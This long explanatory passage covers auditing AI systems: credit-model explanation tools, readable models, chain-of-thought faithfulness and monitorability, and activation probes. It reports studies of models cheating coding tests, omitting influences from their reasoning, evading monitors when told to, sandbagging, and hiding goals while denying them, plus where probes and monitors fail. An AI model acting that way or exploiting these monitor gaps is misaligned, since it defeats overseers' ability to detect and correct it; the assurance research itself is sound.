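The team used the credit records of more than 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card to build four models that predicted who would default within two years. Two fairly simple models, a small neural network and a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability), used 44 inputs each. Two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many decision trees), used 652 each. The team then sampled 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated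 them as if they had been refused credit.

Five technology companies named the four inputs that drove each refusal, and the team did the same with four open-source set-ups. Six of these nine responses used SHAP and three used LIME. The team asked for four inputs because a US refusal notice typically gives four reasons.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the team tested the answers indirectly in two ways. First, it looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the match too. Second, it changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the predicted risk fell below 10%. The team also ran both tests on four inputs picked at random.

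| How the four inputs were chosen | Complex models: match accepted | Complex models: refusal reversed | Logistic regression: match accepted | Logistic regression: refusal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest push towards default | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A low figure is better in the first test, and a high figure is better in the second. LIME's answers were little better than random on the complex models. They beat SHAP's in the second test on the logistic regression, perhaps because LIME approximates a model with a weighted sum and logistic regression is itself built on one. A tool's good record on one type of model is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

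The SHAP row covers the four responses that picked the inputs that pushed most strongly towards default. Two others ranked inputs by the size of their push, regardless of direction, so they could list an input in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. With the worse of these two, the model accepted 24% of the matches. Both kinds of ranking started from the same software, so an auditor needs to know the ranking rule as well as the name of the tool.

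Even the best response reversed only 15% of refusals on the complex models. These models rely on hundreds of overlapping inputs. For instance, separate inputs may record mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and improving one of them has little effect while the others stay bad. The matching test avoids this problem because people who match on one of these inputs tend to match on the rest. Auditors are safer treating a named input as standing for its whole group than as the single cause.

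The companies found counterfactuals much harder. The team asked them for a few changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the proposals worked for 80% of applicants on average, with about eight changes each. For XGBoost, they worked for 36%, with 62 changes each, and the most successful response reached 98% by proposing 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the changes for XGBoost fell outside the range the team had seen in a year of real records. For a quarter to just over a third of applicants, depending on the model, the proposed changes involved none of the inputs that the same company had named as reasons for the refusal, so a lender's reasons for refusing applicants may not tell them what to change.

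The evaluation did not cover the wording that applicants receive. Lenders translate inputs into broader standard phrases, and the team could not test this translation because the data provider had hidden some input names.

Knowing which inputs drive a disparity between groups doesn't reliably help remove it, either. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, the team tested two participants' advice to drop the inputs most related to disparities. The models became less accurate and hardly any fairer, probably because the remaining inputs carried much of the same information. Automated searches for models that were both accurate and fair did better.

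### When the tools disagree

If two tools explain the same refusal, an auditor can count how many inputs appear in both lists. For two lists $T_A$ and $T_B$ of the top $k$ inputs,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}.$$

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposed this measure and five others, which also cover the order of the inputs and the direction of their effects. On the complex credit models, two of the better SHAP responses shared 1.8 of their four inputs on average, an agreement of 0.45. Two LIME responses shared 0.3, an agreement of 0.08. Some of the disagreement was superficial, since one tool might list 30-day late payments and another 60-day ones. When Blattner and colleagues grouped similar inputs, the average SHAP overlap rose to about 2.3 of four.

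Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite tool, or did not know how to decide.

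Some parts of an explanation are more stable than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of Taiwanese credit card defaults. The strongest and weakest inputs mostly kept their ranks, while the ranks of those in the middle varied considerably. A refusal notice that gives four reasons can easily include some of these middle inputs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorting numerical inputs into bands changed the sizes of SHAP values by up to 59 times the tool's sampling noise, but hardly changed the rankings. It is therefore safer to report that "debt was the main factor" than that "debt took off 12.5 points".

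SHAP also seems more stable than other explanation tools. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP's rankings generally more reliable than LIME's, while DiCE, a counterfactual tool, sometimes did little better than chance. Stability also depends on the model being explained. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME's stability score on German credit data was 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.64 for LightGBM, another tree-based model.

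Two methods can agree less than their reported overlap suggests. On another credit model, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten inputs in common, averaged over 100 applicants. The model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP.

Agreement between tools doesn't make an explanation true, and neither does stability, since a tool can name the same wrong input every time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the tools agree more about them. This could reduce confusion for a lender, but an auditor should then stop counting the agreement as independent confirmation. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that the party under audit can make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading, so an attribution chart that shows no influence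 from a sensitive input cannot prove that there is none.

An auditor can test a particular input directly by changing only that input for a sample of applicants and recomputing their scores. The result is exact for those changes and doesn't depend on any attribution tool. However, the test will miss proxies: if the model infers an applicant's neighbourhood from where they shop, changing the postcode field will not reveal that inference.

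### Models that people can read directly

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, such as a points system or a short list of rules. An explanation that matched a black-box model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. The main advantage for an auditor is being able to see every input the model uses directly. If postcode does not appear in a twelve-line points system, the auditor can rule out its direct use more firmly than any list of attributions would allow.

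Interpretable models can be less accurate in practice. In the credit evaluation, XGBoost ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. At a large lender, that gap could mean many bad loans or needless refusals. But one company's model, built for greater interpretability with only 20 inputs, closed nearly half the gap or more, since none of the companies' models scored below 84%. How readable that model was is unclear because its method is proprietary.

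The complex models also generally did better on measures of disparity between groups. An auditor can see how a readable model treats people, but it may still treat them worse than a complex model would.

Simple types of model can become unreadable too. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* that people can only follow connections between a few variables at a time. A decision tree with thousands of branches is therefore hard to interpret, even though each branch is easy to understand. For images and speech, the ICO accepts that a readable model may not be feasible.

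### What the UK regulator asks organisations to extract

The ICO's position on decisions about people is fairly close to Rudin's. It tells organisations to prioritise a readable model and avoid black boxes when a system processes social or demographic data, as a hiring model does. It is less strict about biological and physical data, but a hospital choosing a high-impact system should give heavy weight to safety and performance.

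An organisation may still use a black box if it has considered the risks and has suitable tools to explain the results. ICO suggests that it should be able to extract:

- a picture of how the model works, for example a graph of how the score changes with one input
- the importance of each input and the interactions between inputs, for single decisions and for the model as a whole
- the changes in behaviour or circumstances that would have led to a different decision

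It should also record why it chose the model, how each version differs from the last, and who is responsible for checking that the system can be explained. These records would save an auditor a lot of time.

The ICO lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals among the available tools, but warns that such tools are often imperfect approximations and wants organisations to pass that warning on to the people who use the explanations. It treats fidelity to the model's behaviour as the main goal but sets no threshold or test for it. The matching test from the credit evaluation would be a reasonable starting point.

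The guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received royal assent on 19 June 2025. By July 2026, ICO had added a notice that all of the Act's data protection provisions were in force. It is unclear from the notice whether ICO has revised the guidance to match, so an organisation should check the current law before relying on the guidance.

### Language models with readable checkpoints

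Nobody knows how to write a capable language model as a points system. Yang (2026) argues in a position paper, *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, that making every part of one readable would sacrifice too much of its capacity. Language models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. An activation of 5,000 numbers has room for only 5,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so. A model that had to keep its concepts at exact right angles would lose most of its capacity.

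Yang proposes placing readable checkpoints between stretches of ordinary neural computation. At each checkpoint, the model would have to express its intermediate result in terms people understand, and the rest of the computation would have to depend on that result. In the paper's example, a system that handles refund requests exposes the refund amount as a checkpoint, where a person or a program can inspect and correct it before the refund is paid. Earlier "concept bottleneck" models had only one such checkpoint, which Yang considers too few to trace an error to its source.

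The paper contains no experiments, and Yang acknowledges that existing systems of this type mostly have small neural components and handle one narrow field. A general version would need a vocabulary of concepts as broad as a language model's. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand, never reached that breadth. The computation between checkpoints would also stay opaque, so an auditor could stop a £4,000 refund on a £40 order without learning why the model chose that amount.

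## Can a model's own written reasoning serve as evidence?

Before answering a hard question, many language models write out intermediate steps that look like readable checkpoints. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Reading them is the easiest way to view a language model's working, because an assurer needs no special tools and can follow most of the text with little technical knowledge. It can also save a lot of time. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that people can hardly review 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. If the model wrote beforehand that it would make the tests pass without fixing the fault, a reviewer can find the problem by reading that one sentence.

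A language model's answer need not depend on the steps it has written, whereas Yang's checkpoints would force the later computation to depend on them.

### Needed reasoning and explanations after the fact

A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a long calculation may not fit into one step. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the text becomes part of the input for every later token. A small model asked for 23 × 47 might write 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161, then add them to get 1,081. If it could not have reached 1,081 without those lines, they are part of the calculation that produced the answer.

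When a model explains its answer afterwards, the answer is already in the text, and the model produces a plausible account of it. Unless the model has been trained to predict its own behaviour, there is little reason to expect this account to match the computation that produced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can have the same defect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

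*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests, which Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023, for telling the two apart:

- ask for the answer with no reasoning at all
- insert a mistake into the reasoning
- reword the reasoning without changing its meaning
- replace it with meaningless filler

In the example, a tester could change 920 to 930. A model that relies on the line should then answer 1,091. If it still answers 1,081, it may not have needed the line, or it may have corrected the mistake.

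*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews work that found reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of reasoning to task difficulty. An assurer therefore has more reason to trust the steps behind a complicated fraud investigation than those behind a yes-or-no answer the model could have given immediately.

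### Planting a hint

Those tests measure whether the written steps matter, but they can't reveal an influence that the steps leave out. For that, researchers plant an influence themselves. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, they look for the hint in the reasoning. The faithfulness rate is

$$f = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

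In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, ranging in size from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. It used 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained a hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate.

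Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. The first was to search for telltale phrases and send unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The second was to have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
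| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The row about the professor has the widest gap. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude judged that the reasoning did not rely on the professor's opinion. An assurer who sees a faithfulness rate should ask whether a mention alone counted as faithful.

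The wording of the hints also affects the acknowledgement rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A rate for one kind of influence also does not carry over to another. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

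These rates limit what an assurer can conclude from silence. Suppose a lender claims that its language model ignores an applicant's neighbourhood, and the reasoning never mentions it. If the model acknowledges a share $f$ of the influences that act on it, its reasoning will be silent about the rest, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is at most

$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{no influence})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{influence})} \le \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

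The ratio is no more than 1.3 at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%, so silence is almost worthless as evidence. It reaches 3.3 at Young's average of 69.7% and about 10 at the best model's 89.9%. An assurer may get a better test by changing only the neighbourhood, as they can with a scoring model's postcode field, because this test doesn't depend on the reasoning.

The final answer that users see is usually a worse source than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The data don't establish Young's suggestion that the models suppress the information, because the questions asked for one option and a short answer has little room for an acknowledgement. Still, an assurer who receives only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

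### Monitorability and its decline

Incomplete written reasoning may still reveal the behaviour an assurer is worried about. Monitorability is how easily a reader of the reasoning can detect a specified behaviour. The definition in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also covers what a monitor can detect from the model's actions. The monitor is usually a second language model, because there is too much text for people to read.

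OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measures it. The model performs a task, and the monitor answers a question about what the model did. The question may be whether a planted hint influenced the answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding test. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI then compares its judgements with the known truth and combines two rates:

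$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

On these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions. They also generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

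OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and when testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also reports no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

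The caveat about artificial tests applies more to the evasion than to the decline, because Astra also scored lower in OpenAI's standard tests, in which nobody encouraged it to hide anything. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap mostly closed, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra cited the planted information more often in its final answers.

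Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without it, Astra can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model evades monitors. But if the estimate is roughly right, Astra needs written reasoning for a considerably narrower range of tasks than Sol does.

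In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the form or content of long reasoning only 0.3% of the time. OpenAI took this as a good sign, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. The accompanying study found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, weakened the ability to control reasoning. But in Astra the ability grew during such training, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released the model.

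### Why graders should not see the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, automated graders score the model's work, and training makes high-scoring patterns more common. If a grader can read the model's reasoning and deducts points for plans to cheat, the model can score higher either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down. The grader cannot distinguish between the two, so training may remove the evidence of cheating but leave the behaviour. OpenAI therefore tries to keep the reasoning hidden from its graders, and writes in the system card that it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra.

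Developers can accidentally grade a model's written reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such mistakes give a misleading picture of current models. An assessor might take bad behaviour for an honest error because the reasoning contains no sign of intent. Clean reasoning from such a model is weaker evidence than the same text from a model whose reasoning nobody graded.

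### Preserving it without resting on it

Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* similarly argues that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions alone, but that changes in training, data or scale might destroy this advantage. People who hold this view want developers to protect the advantage.

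Some critics objected to Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so do more computation before writing each token. Fortune (2026) reports that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that Astra's architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning.

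Others think assurers should already be planning to do without models' written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, puts the chances "very high" that within a year developers will no longer be able to use the reasoning as they do now. That may be too pessimistic, but some safety results already depend on the reasoning. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a new training method cut from 13% to 0.4% the rate at which the o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted information. OpenAI acknowledged that its results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. If a later model's reasoning is less informative, repeating the study on that model would provide weaker evidence, even if the percentages were the same.

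There are strong reasons to preserve written reasoning, and also strong reasons not to let a release depend on the absence of anything suspicious in it. A written plan to cheat is worth acting on even if the model's reasoning is often incomplete, and agents' reasoning also helped investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A record with nothing suspicious in it needs support from behavioural tests, logs of actions or activations. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but the system card does not give the limit.

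Outsiders are starting to test the assumption directly. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. One claim it will assess is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert the developer's intentions.

### What an assurer should ask

The assurer should find out whether the text is the model's raw reasoning or a summary, because a summary may omit the one sentence that matters. Users often get a summary, as they did in ChatGPT according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. Summaries may be missing altogether, as up to 80% were in the UK institute's tests of Astra on long simulated cyberattacks. Access can also differ between versions. Apollo had Astra's raw reasoning for two of its three days of testing but never had Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

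The developer should also say whether any grader saw the reasoning during training, including by accident, and in which training runs. Training records that an assurer can check are stronger evidence than the developer's confidence that this did not happen. It is also sensible to ask about rewards for brevity, since they could leave less reasoning to read without penalising any particular thought.

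Finally, the assurer needs to know which behaviours the reasoning has been shown to reveal, in the model version that customers use and at the length of reasoning they will get. The results should include how many real cases the monitor caught and how many innocent ones it flagged. OpenAI has published data and code from its monitorability tests so that others can rerun them, although some tests rely on private data. The test has to match the claim, so a good score for detecting cheating in coding tasks would not assure a hospital that the reasoning reveals when a patient's opinion has swayed the model's advice.

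## How can a classifier on activations flag a stated property?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, and it can estimate whether a stated property is present. The property might be that a user wants help with a cyberattack, that a message contains personal data, or that the model has just contradicted something it read earlier. Because the model computes activations whatever it writes, a probe can be used even when the model's written reasoning may leave out the property an assurer is looking for.

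### Building a linear probe

The simplest type is the linear probe. Suppose a bank wants to know when customers ask its chatbot for investment advice, which the chatbot must not give. An analyst would build the probe in five steps:

1. Collect labelled examples, say 1,000 messages that ask for investment advice and 1,000 that do not. The two sets should otherwise be alike, so the second needs questions such as "What is a bond?" as well as lost cards and forgotten passwords.
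2. Run each message through the model and record the activation $h$ at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all of them.
3. Fit the formula $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for requests for advice and close to 0 for everything else. The language model itself does not change.
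4. Choose a threshold for $p$ above which the probe raises a flag.
5. Test the probe on data of a different kind, such as long conversations if the training messages were short.

If an activation had only three numbers, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and the probe had weights $(1.2, 0.4, -2)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum would be $2.4 - 0.4 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and $p$ would be about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe would not flag the message.

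The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and the team wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests.

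A probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations. If the activations for each token consist of 5,000 numbers, a linear probe adds about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each request. By comparison, the separate text classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A developer can therefore run a probe on every request, though an outside assurer usually has to rely on the developer to do so.

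### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations have the property, and a probe flags 90% of those 1,000. The table compares two false positive rates (the share of conversations without the property that the probe flags).

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
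| All flags | 10,890 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 90% |
| Accuracy over all conversations | 98.99% | 99.98% |

In general, if the property occurs in a share $\pi$ of conversations, and the probe has a catch rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

An auditor needs to know the probe's catch rate and false positive rate at the threshold in use, and roughly how common the property is. The auditor learns very little from an accuracy figure alone, even one as high as 99%. A probe that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate here, because 999,000 of the conversations lack the property. The probe with the 1% false positive rate would be 94.5% accurate on a test set split evenly between conversations with and without the property.

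A stricter threshold will not usually turn the first column into the second, because it also misses more real cases. A false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to verify. By the $3/n$ rule for clean tests, supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 innocent conversations with no false alarms.

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random case with the property above a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it doesn't give the number of false alarms.

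### Probes in production

Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with prompting the same model to classify each request.

| | Plain linear probe | Probe chosen for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, legitimate cybersecurity questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
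| Missed, short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed, attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contain the harmful request, they make up less than 0.006% of the average, and the probe will almost certainly miss the request. The better design scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. The team trained it only on short prompts, yet it nearly matched a probe trained on long ones at 22 times the cost. But a better design did not help much with attacks rewritten as stories.

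Even the better probe would raise many false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were a short attack and the rest ordinary, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. This matters less if a flag only triggers a second check. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on 8% of requests gave fewer weighted errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

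If a second, more expensive check of the 10,890 flags from the earlier example clears 99% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones, 955 flags remain, about 90% of them correct. The expensive check runs on only 1.1% of the conversations. This works only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) offers some evidence that a probe and a text classifier do. In its tests, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did, so a cascade needs a second stage that is good at clearing them.

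### Detecting deception

Deception is harder to label. Researchers usually count a model as lying if it states something false while believing the opposite. They infer the belief from evidence such as the model's correct answer to the same question when nothing in the prompt encourages a lie.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive, followed by the same factual statement in both cases. The probe learns to identify which instruction the model received from its activations over the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true.

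The original study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73.2%.

These probes also generalise unevenly. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. With the standard wording, the average AUROC across ten test sets was 0.689. On one set, in which pressure leads the model to misstate facts it otherwise states correctly, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so a near-perfect score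 on data similar to the training data is weak evidence that a probe will work elsewhere.

A probe can learn a feature that tends to accompany deception rather than deception itself. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception probes flagged fiction and role play. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-play examples and tested it on deliberate underperformance, where its AUROC was only 0.606. The usual remedy is to include innocent examples that share the misleading feature, such as honest fiction, in the training data, but this works only for features that somebody has thought of.

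Deception may also have no single signal that a probe can find. *Caught in the Act* (2025) removed from the activations the direction that a probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left and repeatedly found further directions related to deception. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the specific kind of deception that an organisation fears. Their average AUROC was 0.721 with the best single probe and 0.797 when they picked the best probe for each test set in hindsight, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem can't do.

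Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on models told to lie also work on models trained to lie. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as underperforming on maths questions in English, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. Median scores for the two probes and a classifier based on token probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief.

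Later that year, FAR.AI's Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more varied training data and larger probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, most ending in a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". To test a new statement or action, they appended a similar question, filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

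On simulated agents that were secretly pursuing a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The strongest text monitor scored 0.977, but it was given only the agent's actions, not its reasoning. The gap was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotaging steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. These thresholds were set on the test data, so the detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

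Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, just over 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the maths underperformer. A simpler method compared the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial. It did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe. An assurer with access to token probabilities should try the simpler method first.

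The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. An auditor who had tested only the free version would have missed the problem.

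Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several, and a strong hope, that they can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. The newer results considerably strengthen the case for the weak hope but do not justify the strong one, because the same probe can do very well in one setting and fail in another.

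### Predicting when an agent needs a tool

Probes can also monitor more routine failures. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied agents that can call external tools, for instance to look up a company's accounts or send a message. One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the tool call carries low, medium or high risk. Both read the model's state just before it acts, so an operator could pause a risky action.

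They ran the probes on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Before fitting the probes, they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, each of which may match a concept. This makes it easier to see what a probe relies on, but probes on the raw activations predicted better on test data from the same source as the training data.

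| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, whether a tool is needed | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy, level of risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy if every call were labelled low-risk | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls identified as high-risk | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The probe for risk looks better than the probe for tool need, but most of its accuracy comes from the large number of low-risk calls. Labelling every call low-risk would be nearly as accurate and would miss every high-risk call. The last row is a better measure of the probe's value, and it shows that the probe still missed about three in ten high-risk calls. The accuracy for tool need is more informative because the two classes were nearly equal in size. On GPT-OSS, that probe flagged 74% of the steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 23% of those that did not.

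### Present in the model, but not necessarily used

A probe's success does not establish that the model uses the information the probe finds, as with the classifier for a user's declared politics. In the tool study, Tatsat and Shater replayed test conversations, and GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 343 steps that needed one. The probe had indicated the need in about 258 of those steps, so the information was apparently there and the model did not act on it. However, the probe may have picked up the topic of the conversation rather than the model's own assessment. The most predictive features had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language".

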